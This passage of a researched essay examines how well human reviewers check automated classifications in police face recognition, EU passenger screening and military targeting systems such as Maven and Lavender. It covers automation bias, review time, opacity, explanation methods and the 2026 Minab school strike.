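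Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. Participants switched to a correct answer from the system 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, so following it helped overall. But they resisted wrong advice no more often than correct advice, switching in 16% of the cases where the system was right and 18% of those where it was wrong.

Their own confidence made a much larger difference. People who had said they were guessing switched about 30% of the time when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched 6.7% of the time in both cases, so confidence made people less likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

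This probably happened in part because the photographs disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants couldn't look again to see who was right. An officer who can still see both faces might do better. A useful test would separately vary whether people judge before seeing the advice and whether the images stay on the screen afterwards.

The final answers were also less accurate than the system alone, at 78.9% against 92.3%, so removing the people would have reduced errors on this task. This counts against the assumption that adding a human reviewer always makes a face match more reliable. It isn't a general argument for automation, because the participants had no professional training and a border officer can also draw on passports, questions and other evidence.

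Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought, what the system advised and what the person finally decided, which is useful even if accuracy doesn't improve. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that investigators record a decision before seeing any scores and document any later change. A supervisor could then see how often the advice changed an officer's mind. The person must, however, answer twice for every case. Hua's participants took about 17 seconds per pair on average, including both answers and the instructions.

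The software's result is harder to conceal from the operator in live face recognition, because an alert already implies a probable match even if the screen hides the score. A police force would have to mix in image pairs that had not triggered an alert, which is close to using seeded cases to test reviewers.

### More time and a second reviewer

Another proposal is a forced delay, which would keep the accept button inactive for several seconds. Experiments by Hua and colleagues and White and colleagues suggest how much the extra time might help, though they did not test such a button. In Hua's results, extending the view of a pair from 2 to 10 seconds raised accuracy by about two percentage points when people had the system's advice (from 77.6% to 79.8%) and by about five when they did not (from about 63% to 68%).

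Wrong advice also reduced accuracy less with the 10-second view (by 31% of its starting level) than with the 2-second view (by 44%). With only two system errors at each speed, though, the difference was not statistically significant.

Extra time helps only if people use it to study the images. In an earlier round of White's passport experiment, students could study each list for as long as they wanted within a one-hour session. They spent an average of about ten seconds on nine photographs and were right in fewer than half the cases. An officer waiting for a button to light up could look at something else in the meantime.

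Requiring a second reviewer to agree can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it also means missing more true matches. In Howard's experiment, volunteers who saw no labels wrongly matched 19% of the pairs showing different people and correctly matched 70% of the pairs showing one person. If two such reviewers had to agree and their errors were unrelated, the false matches would fall to 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4%, but the correct ones would fall to 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%. The actual improvement would be smaller, because some pairs of strangers look alike to almost everyone. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which people working in pairs did less well than independent errors would predict.

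The second reviewer also must not know the first one's answer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants heard the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces, and their own decisions moved towards it. Participants who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. Clearer video made people more accurate but did not significantly reduce this effect.

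The second check at British ports is not independent in this sense, because the immigration officer already knows that a police officer thinks the faces match. This would be solved if the immigration officer also received some pairs that the police had rejected, without being told which ones they were.

Independent review takes less staff time than one might expect. British police make about 300,000 retrospective searches a year. If a second reviewer spent one minute on each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. At ten minutes each, it would take about thirty. Forces could reduce this by checking only the searches that produced a proposed match, but then they would not catch any matches the first reviewer missed.

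### The effort of accepting and rejecting

A screen can also steer an operator towards one answer by making it easier to give. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations and doubts 20 of them. Accepting a recommendation takes one click and five seconds, while rejecting one requires a written reason that takes two minutes. Accepting all 100 takes about 8 minutes, while rejecting the 20 doubtful ones and accepting the rest takes about 47. An officer with a long queue therefore has a reason to accept recommendations despite having doubts about them.

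Critics allege that officials using IPIC, a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases, must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Such a rule would have a legitimate purpose, since developers can use written reasons to find where the tool goes wrong, and managers can use them to spot officials who dismiss good advice. But when an official accepted a bad recommendation, the file would contain no explanation to examine.

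The West Point survey avoided this problem by offering "friendly" and "enemy" as two equally easy choices, so its results may not apply to a system in which disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. A designer who wants reasons could ask for them for both answers, for example by having the officer name the features that match or differ. In the hypothetical queue of 100, two minutes of writing per case would take more than three hours. A faster option is to require reasons only for a random sample of acceptances and rejections, chosen after the officer has answered, so that neither answer is a way to avoid the work.

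## How much checking operators do in practice

Police officers' checking could be worse than that of volunteers in experiments, because officers have other cases waiting, or much better, because they can call a witness or check an alibi as well as compare the faces. The most detailed field evidence comes from a November 2026 report on retrospective face recognition by the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

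### Retrospective searches in England and Wales

A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every match, and the officer should also consider all the other evidence, according to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. In March and April 2026, inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency to see how they used facial recognition.

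Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update. Corroboration means finding separate evidence against the person, such as a witness or phone records that place them at the scene. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as saying that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". These findings show that officers sometimes skip the check, but not how often, because inspectors can find only the cases that leave a trace.

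Less experienced investigators were more likely to ask for a search and often had a weaker grasp of the need to corroborate the result, so this safeguard seems weakest among the people who request searches most often.

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database alongside the inspection. A face recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year.

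Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, and the rest may be better or worse informed. The survey also measured knowledge, not conduct. An officer's answer to the legal question may not predict whether they check an alibi, which can also depend on their workload. Existing training is mostly for database operators, so the investigators who receive the matches may know even less.

Poor records make it hard to learn more. Forces often lacked the information to tell how effectively they used the searches, and the inspectors could not be certain whether bias in the software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch points out that a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

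Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC gives figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on how many did:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The rows cover all 43 regional forces in England and Wales, and only 12 could show that they had done the audit. Some of the 22 may have checked their records but not sent in the form. Even so, the national council can't rely on these audits to find out whether officers check matches properly.

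The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has also audited several forces, and its *Facial recognition in policing* describes the results of the first five audits as mixed. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire Police and London's Metropolitan Police received the better rating of "reasonable", although Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that three of the ICO's 18 recommendations on the Met's retrospective searches were urgent.

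A "reasonable" rating means that a force has procedures to support compliance with data protection law, but it is little evidence of whether officers compare faces carefully when they are busy.

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead for the database, told LBC that matches are leads and that investigators must carry out further checks. She said work had already begun to strengthen training, oversight and performance monitoring.

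### Arrests without other evidence in the United States

In the United States, the evidence comes from journalists rather than a national inspectorate. For *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), the Washington Post examined documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those departments had policies requiring officers to corroborate such leads. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

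Fifteen of the 23 departments made at least one such arrest, but the share of arrests made this way could be far smaller, because a department that made one in a thousand arrests this way counts the same as one that did so every week. The 23 may also be unusual, since many American departments keep few records of their searches. Those that do might be more careful than the rest, or might just use the technology more.

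The finding is still stronger than the British survey in one respect, because it concerns what officers did. An officer who has independent evidence has good reason to mention it when justifying an arrest, so its absence from the file probably means that the officer had none. The person arrested may still have been guilty, since an uncorroborated match can be correct, but the officer took an unjustified risk by relying on it.

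Better checking would not satisfy every critic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers face recognition too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### Reviewers who reject what the system flags

Some reviewers reject automated results. Officers in London did not stop four of the ten people whom live cameras falsely flagged. If they dismissed all four when reviewing the alerts on screen, human review prevented 40% of the possible wrongful stops. With only ten cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

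Under a 2016 European Union directive, each member state has a unit that screens air passengers by comparing airline booking records with police databases and with risk criteria, such as suspicious combinations of route and payment. An official must individually review every automated hit before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

The European Commission's 2020 review of the directive reported that automated processing had flagged 0.59% of passengers and that the units had passed on 0.11%. Of every million passengers, the software therefore flagged about 5,900, and the officials discarded about 4,800 (81%) of those. Citing the Commission's data, the EU's Court of Justice noted in its 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains* that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

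These officials clearly don't approve everything, which suggests that human review isn't always a formality. But many of the errors are probably easy to find. Booking records often lack a date of birth, so the software can confuse a traveller with a wanted person of the same name. An official who looks up the date of birth can dismiss the hit in a minute. This check works because the official uses a fact the software didn't have, whereas someone comparing two face images usually has only what the software has already compared.

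The discard rate shows that officials intervened often, but the figures don't show how often their decisions were correct. Officials may have discarded some correct hits, and some of the 1,100 people they passed on may have been of no interest to the police.

### Maven and the time available per target

Military reviewers face more recommendations, and there is less public record of how they handle them. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who described the artillery targeter clicking "accept", reports that the number of targets Maven can process in a day has risen from about 1,000 to 5,000. The American military says that commanders, not the software, decide what to strike.

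In her earlier article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Manson reported one targeting officer's estimate that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The estimate doesn't include how many mistakes he made at either pace.

Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on the target. It may take a few seconds to confirm that a clear photograph shows a tank, but it could take days of watching to confirm that a particular house is a command post and that no family lives there. Manson also reported that soldiers in the unit identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time and less often in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but at that level of accuracy, a soldier who accepted every identification would have let through many errors that careful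 checking could have caught.

Maven's larger volume could leave reviewers little time for each item. Suppose 20 people each work one 12-hour shift a day and must review 5,000 items a day between them. They have 14,400 minutes in total, or 2.88 minutes per item, with no allowance for meals, meetings or second opinions. Twenty is a realistic size for a small targeting team. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an American army exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

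| Items a day | Time per item with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 min 24 s | 21 |
| 2,500 | 5 min 46 s | 53 |
| 5,000 | 2 min 53 s | 105 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how long American reviewers spend. Maven's 5,000 is a processing capacity, and people may review only a small part of what the system can produce. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, but staff may have examined many of them weeks or months before. A real operation may also have far more than 20 people reviewing Maven's output.

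The commander of such a team could refuse to shorten the reviews. At 15 minutes per item, the 20 people would review 960 items a day and leave the other 4,040 unexamined. Each review would be careful, but the order of the queue would determine which fifth of the targets a person considers.

### The dispute over Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claim about review time comes from intelligence officers who described Lavender, an Israeli database, to +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters were men and a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

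They also said that early in the war, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, after which the army approved the list for general use. If 10% of the 37,000 names reported at one point were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The sex check would have caught only the women among them, and would have missed a male civil servant or a man with a militant's old phone.

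Even the 10% figure depends on whom the checkers counted as members. It would change if they included, say, a policeman employed by the Hamas government. A sample drawn from the list also can't be used to estimate how many members the system left out.

The Israeli military denies that Lavender identifies militants, which directly contradicts the officers' account of what the list was for. The two accounts of review time could both be true, because an army can require independent verification even if some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it.

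In December 2024, the Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* reported, citing people familiar with the practice, that the rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. Even a one-piece requirement contradicts the idea that the army required only a glance at the target's sex. But a soldier told the newspaper that in some cases, poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

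All of these accounts come from anonymous insiders or from an institution defending its conduct. Six officers can describe what they saw in their own units, but they can't establish an average for the whole army, and readers can't check how typical they were. The 20-second figure is therefore credible evidence that some reviews were very short, but not that most were, although critics often quote it as the usual length. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the times and results of its reviews, but it has not done so.

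The argument over the Gospel, which recommends mainly buildings, is more about how many targets it produces. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system had produced 100 in one day, and that the army attacked half of them. Analysts may have rejected some of the others, but commanders may also have run out of aircraft or time, or the war may have ended first, so the unattacked half is not clear evidence of careful review.

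In November 2023, the military described the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. If analysts identify targets without seeing the recommendation, a growing match means that the software is learning to reproduce expert judgement, but if they see it first, the match may be growing because they are following the software. The military says the Gospel produces targets faster without lowering their quality, and that claim depends on which of these is happening.

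### Why rare errors are hard to notice

EU officials who review flagged passengers expect most hits to be wrong, whereas London's officers rarely see a false alert. POST counted ten false alerts out of 2,077, or about one in 208. At that rate, an officer who has handled 100 alerts would have a 62% chance of never having seen a false one. Experience would have taught that officer to expect every alert to be correct, and nearly all of them are.

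*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured how often people miss targets that seldom appear. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

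Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added breast scans with known results to the normal workload of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of the misses in these experiments may be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers change an answer they had just given, and most of the effect disappeared. The volunteers had got used to pressing "nothing there" and sometimes pressed it before they had finished thinking. An undo button for approvals would be a simple way to catch such errors, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who had stopped looking carefully.

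Rarity also changes what happens to a reviewer who does look carefully. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 2% of correct ones. In 1,000 recommendations:

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected by mistake | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 70 | 18 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 20 | 26% |

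The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but when only 1% of recommendations are wrong, about three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes. A supervisor who checked them would usually find that the software was right, and the reviewer could reasonably decide to stop objecting. That would end the mistaken rejections but also let through the seven errors the reviewer had been catching. Whether this is better depends on the stakes. Police may lose some leads if twenty face matches are wrongly dismissed, while seven wrongly approved air strikes could kill dozens of people.

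Reviewers could correct their habits if they found out about the errors they let through. Police officers using live cameras often find out within minutes, because the person they stop can show identification. Someone reviewing targets from a distant headquarters may never learn that a man who was killed was a civilian, particularly if the army records him as a militant because the system had flagged him.

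## Why operators often cannot see the grounds for a classification

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can test a classification only against the evidence they can see. Often they see only a label, a score and a sentence or two, while the grounds for the label are in a model, training examples, a secret file or another program. Engineers call this opacity. It has four main sources, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

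### Four sources of opacity

A learned model is opaque because it contains no rule that a person could read. An officer using a points-based screening model can see that paying cash added three points. A neural network instead passes an image through millions of multiplications and additions, using numbers adjusted in training, and usually no single number represents a feature such as a scar or a chin. An engineer could print all these numbers and still not know why a pair of faces scored 0.70, so the reviewer can't tell whether the score rests on anything relevant. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag on many of the horse pictures.

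Training labels determine what a system's output means. For faces, "match" means that two photographs show the same person, which can usually be checked against other records. "Combatant" and "threat" mean whatever the people who labelled the training examples thought they meant. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl gives the example of a system that identifies threats from the way people walk. If its training data leave out people with disabilities, it may flag a civilian who uses a walking aid. The reviewer sees the output but not the assumption behind it, and is unlikely to notice the mistake if they share that assumption.

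Test results may not reveal the problem, because testers often compare the model's answers with labels of the same kind. Suppose a model agrees with its labels in 95% of cases, but the labels are right in only 80%. If there are only two possible answers, the model is right in 75% to 85% of cases, so an advertised accuracy of 95% is at least ten percentage points too high.

Operators sometimes lack facts that others know but keep secret. A company may withhold its test results as a trade secret. An intelligence agency may tell an analyst what a source reported but not who the source was, and the analyst may then think two reports corroborate each other when both came from the same informant. These facts could be shared without further research if those who hold them gave permission, but an agency has a good reason to refuse if disclosure would endanger the informant.

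Chains of systems hide uncertainty that arose at earlier steps. For example, one program translates a message, another searches the translation for suspicious phrases, and a third adds the result to a person's score. An analyst who reads the score can't see that the translation was doubtful, even if all three programs are simple and well documented.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives a similar list and adds procedural opacity, which comes from a lack of documentation, training or time. It warns that commanders may rely on a picture of events they can't check when they judge whether an attack is lawful.

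### How an old record becomes a ranked target

Suppose an analyst correctly recorded a building beside a naval base as a barracks in 2012. The navy moved out, a clinic moved in, and nobody updated the record. Years later, labelling software uses the record and the building's position to label it "military, 0.95". A ranking program takes every building that scores above 0.90 and places this one 12th of 300 because it is close to the base's headquarters. A language model then writes: "Naval barracks beside the headquarters. High priority."

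Every program has worked as its designers intended, but the reviewer reads a confidently worded, outdated description of a building. None of the programs has formally decided anything. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from reported Israeli practice in Gaza that such tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They dispute the common view that the tools merely assist.

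The chain also makes one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose records this old are right 70% of the time, and the reviewer sees that the record, the label and the summary all agree. If these were three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, and the building had been as likely to be military as civilian beforehand, their agreement would raise the probability that it was military to

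$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

But the label and the summary both come from the record. The clinic is just as close to the base as the barracks was, so the building's position adds no evidence and the probability is still 70%.

Many checks that look thorough would only repeat the error:

| Check | What it can catch | Could it reveal the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the record | A mistake in the summary | No |
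| Run a second model on the same data | A fault in the first model | No |
| Confirm that the coordinates match the record | A typing error | No |
| Look up the record's date | A record that needs fresh evidence | Not directly |
| Compare a new satellite image with one from 2012 | New walls, entrances or markings | Often |
| Search maps and business listings | A publicly known civilian use | Often |
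| Watch the building for several days | Who comes and goes | Usually |

Even a new image can mislead someone who already knows that a building is labelled a barracks, because they may interpret a new wall as a sign of extra security. A better test is to ask an analyst who hasn't seen the label what the building is.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-led campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more.

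The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The evidence that the building had changed was therefore about nine years old when the missile struck.

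Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) cites an early account from the American investigation that officers at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but the relevant systems didn't communicate and the note went unseen. The failure was in the chain of records, so even a perfectly transparent model would not have fixed it.

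The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission described different intelligence. The mission concluded that the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. Both accounts could be true, since a false report about a commander would seem more plausible if the database still listed the building as military. The mission also found that American forces had failed to update their intelligence, and it judged their conduct reckless rather than merely negligent.

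No published official finding establishes that AI contributed to the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists. These sources said that the compound had probably already been on such a list, and that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame.

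Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery all contributed. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its report and said the investigation was continuing. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the March denials because it describes what the investigators concluded, but its October story doesn't specify what the AI did. Software might have nominated the school, moved it up a list or summarised its file. Staff might also have skipped a check because they assumed software had done it.

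Senior officials said that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons in the campaign, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). This general use of AI doesn't show how this building was chosen.

Albergotti also describes a weakness in the normal checks. People review a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different times. The comparison therefore happens only after a person has noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab. Running the comparison on every old record would be more useful, which supports Albergotti's argument that AI could have helped to prevent the strike. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

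### What a language model can lose in a summary

Accounts differ on what language models do in American targeting. Albergotti reports that Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times says Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If Claude suggests targets, its mistakes could determine which cases reviewers see at all, rather than only affecting one reviewer's decision, as a mistake in a summary could.

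A summary has to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to drop because sentences read well without them. Suppose the barracks record contains this note: "Imagery from 2012 suggests naval use. Moderate confidence. Not re-examined since." A model shortens this to "The building is a naval barracks." The summary omits the date, the type of evidence, the analyst's level of confidence and the warning that nobody had re-examined the site.

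Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to state findings more broadly than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate. Three of them overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This kind of error would turn "suggests" into "is". The percentages don't transfer to Maven, because newer models may do better and intelligence reports mark uncertainty more formally than scientific papers do.

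Links to sources can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on answers that came with supporting details, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. A targeting summary could link each claim to a dated document. In the barracks example, however, the link would lead to the 2012 record, so it would help only if the reviewer noticed the date and looked for something newer.

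### Three kinds of explanation

The usual remedy for opacity is to have the system explain its output. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme that promised new systems able to explain their reasoning and describe their own strengths and weaknesses. Most methods give a reviewer one of three things.

Feature attribution divides the credit for a score among the inputs. Suppose the labelling software gives an average building a score of 0.20. The barracks record alone would raise the score to 0.80, closeness to the base alone would raise it to 0.50, and the two together would raise it to 0.95. A common method, the Shapley value, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The record adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, an average of 0.525. Closeness to the base adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second,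 an average of 0.225. The two averages add up to 0.75, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.95. For an image, similar methods produce a heat map of the areas that most affected the score.

Since most of the score depends on the record, this attribution would give the reviewer a good reason to check it, but wouldn't show that the record was wrong.

An example-based explanation shows past cases that the model treats as similar. For the barracks, it might show three other naval buildings with the same layout. A reviewer can judge whether the resemblance is relevant, but if earlier analysts mislabelled those buildings too, the examples will seem to confirm the error.

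A confidence estimate gives the probability that an output is right. Engineers call it calibrated if, for example, 95% of the outputs marked 95% are correct. But a calibrated estimate can still be too high for some groups of outputs. Suppose 1,000 buildings have labels marked 95%. For 900 of them, the record is recent and the label is right 98% of the time. For the other 100, the record is old and the label is right 70% of the time. About 952 labels are correct, so the estimate is calibrated overall, but it is far too high for the buildings with old records.

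### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation can make a person more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave people AI advice on loan applications, with explanations through either a dashboard or a chat. People who used the chat understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups still relied on the advice too much, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

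Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the relevant area of the image highlighted, while others saw similar images from past cases.

| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with highlighted areas | With similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
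| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting helped physicians accept good advice, but when the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. Physicians can examine the evidence in an X-ray, but an analyst reading a label based on an old record might have nothing comparable on the screen.

Explanations help more when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI help. In difficult mazes, explanations that made the AI's route quick to check reduced reliance on wrong answers. A heat map over two faces does not let an operator check a match in this way, because it shows where the software found similarity but not whether the faces belong to the same person.

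The case for confidence estimates is stronger, provided that they are accurate and people can see them. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right, and that longer explanations increased people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence helped people judge more accurately which answers were right. Such rewording would have helped little in the barracks case, because the software itself was too confident.

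Explanations are more useful to developers than to reviewers. Lapuschkin's team used heat maps to discover that the horse classifier relied on the tag. A developer who finds such a fault can correct it before anyone uses the system, but a reviewer with three minutes per case has little chance of finding it.

### Independent evidence and known error rates

Sceptics of explanation reply that a reviewer doesn't need to know how a model works. People use thermometers without understanding them, because they know roughly how accurate the readings are and can take a second one. On this view, the reviewer should be given error rates from tests on similar cases and at least one source of evidence that the system didn't use.

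This works well in the barracks example. Suppose an analyst who hasn't seen the label studies a new image. Such analysts spot signs of civilian use at 80% of civilian buildings and mistakenly report them at 5% of military ones. If the analyst reports such signs, the probability that the building is military falls from 70% to about 13%. If not, it rises to about 92%, which is close to the 93% that the repeated record had falsely suggested, but is now supported by new evidence. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the labelling software in either case.

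Police can often work this way too. A passport or a solid alibi can show that a face match is wrong, regardless of how the network produced its score. Error rates alone are less useful because they don't identify which alerts are wrong. Participants in Hua's face-matching experiment knew the system's error rate and still followed its wrong answers about as readily as its correct ones. A police force can use the error rate to decide how much checking to require, but the officer still needs evidence about the particular face.

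A reviewer needs to be able to tell whether supporting evidence is independent. Someone at Minab might have found a second database that listed the school as military without knowing that both databases had copied the same old entry. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer needs to know where each fact came from, when somebody last checked it, and which other outputs depend on it, but doesn't need to see inside the model. Secrecy can keep even this information from the reviewer.

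Corroboration also can't settle a dispute about what a label means. Ten sources may agree that a man works for a ministry run by an armed group, but that doesn't establish that he is a combatant, even if the people who trained the system counted every employee as one. The reviewer has to see the definition and compare it with the law. Someone the system has wrongly flagged may also need an explanation, because they can't answer an accusation without knowing its grounds.

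## What the system never shows the operator

Independent evidence can correct a wrong classification only if someone reviews the case. No operator reviews a face that scored 0.63 when the threshold is 0.64, or looks for a suspect whose photograph isn't on the list. These omissions are also the hardest errors to count.

### From the watchlist to the record

Selection begins with the choice of whom to watch or list. A search of the Police National Database can find only people whom police have photographed in custody. Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that these include many people who were never charged or were later cleared. A search can therefore return an innocent person with an old arrest, and it will miss a guilty person who has never been arrested. People can ask the police to remove their image, but fewer than an estimated 5,300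 a year do so.

The threshold then removes most of the remaining cases, and officers remove more by choosing which alerts to follow up. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, points out that if officers accept a match but never speak to the person, nobody learns whether it was correct. Suppose software raises 100 alerts and officers approach 60 of the people, confirming 54 matches and disproving 6. Precision is 90% among the checked alerts but could be anywhere from 54% to 94% among all 100.

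The 90% would be a fair estimate for all the alerts if officers had chosen the 60 at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that an equivalent rule holds in medicine, where the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked, but not if doctors also use other information. Officers probably approach the people who look most like the photograph, so 90% is probably too high.

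Some uses of a system never enter the public record. Wilding and Milmo found that 13 of the UK's 45 territorial police forces had denied making retrospective face recognition searches in 2022, although Home Office figures showed thousands of searches by those forces. Humberside Police said it had mistakenly answered a question about live face recognition instead. The Metropolitan Police made 24,677 retrospective searches that year but had no figure for the arrests that followed.

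Losses compound at each step. Of 100 people wanted for burglary in a city, perhaps 60 are on the watchlist, 30 of those walk past a camera, 27 trigger an alert and officers stop 20. The software's recall is 90% (27 of 30), but the operation has found only a fifth of the people wanted.

### One alert log, two possible recalls

An operator cannot work out even the software's own recall, the share of watchlisted people it flags, from its alerts. If a million people walk past a camera, 1,000 of them on the watchlist, and the software flags 900 of those and 100 other people, its recall is 90%. If 10,000 of the million were on the watchlist and the software raised the same alerts, with the same 900 correct, its recall would be 9%.

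| | 1,000 listed people pass | 10,000 listed people pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 900 |
| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Listed people missed | 100 | 9,100 |
| Recall | 90% | 9% |

The operator sees the same thousand alerts whether the system's recall is 90% or 9%. A perfect operator would reject all 100 false alerts and raise precision to 100%, but recall would not change. The British railway trial also left recall uncertain.

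### Outcomes known only where someone acted

Developers who want to test or improve a system face a related difficulty. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. If software recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, no outcome shows which recommendation was right.

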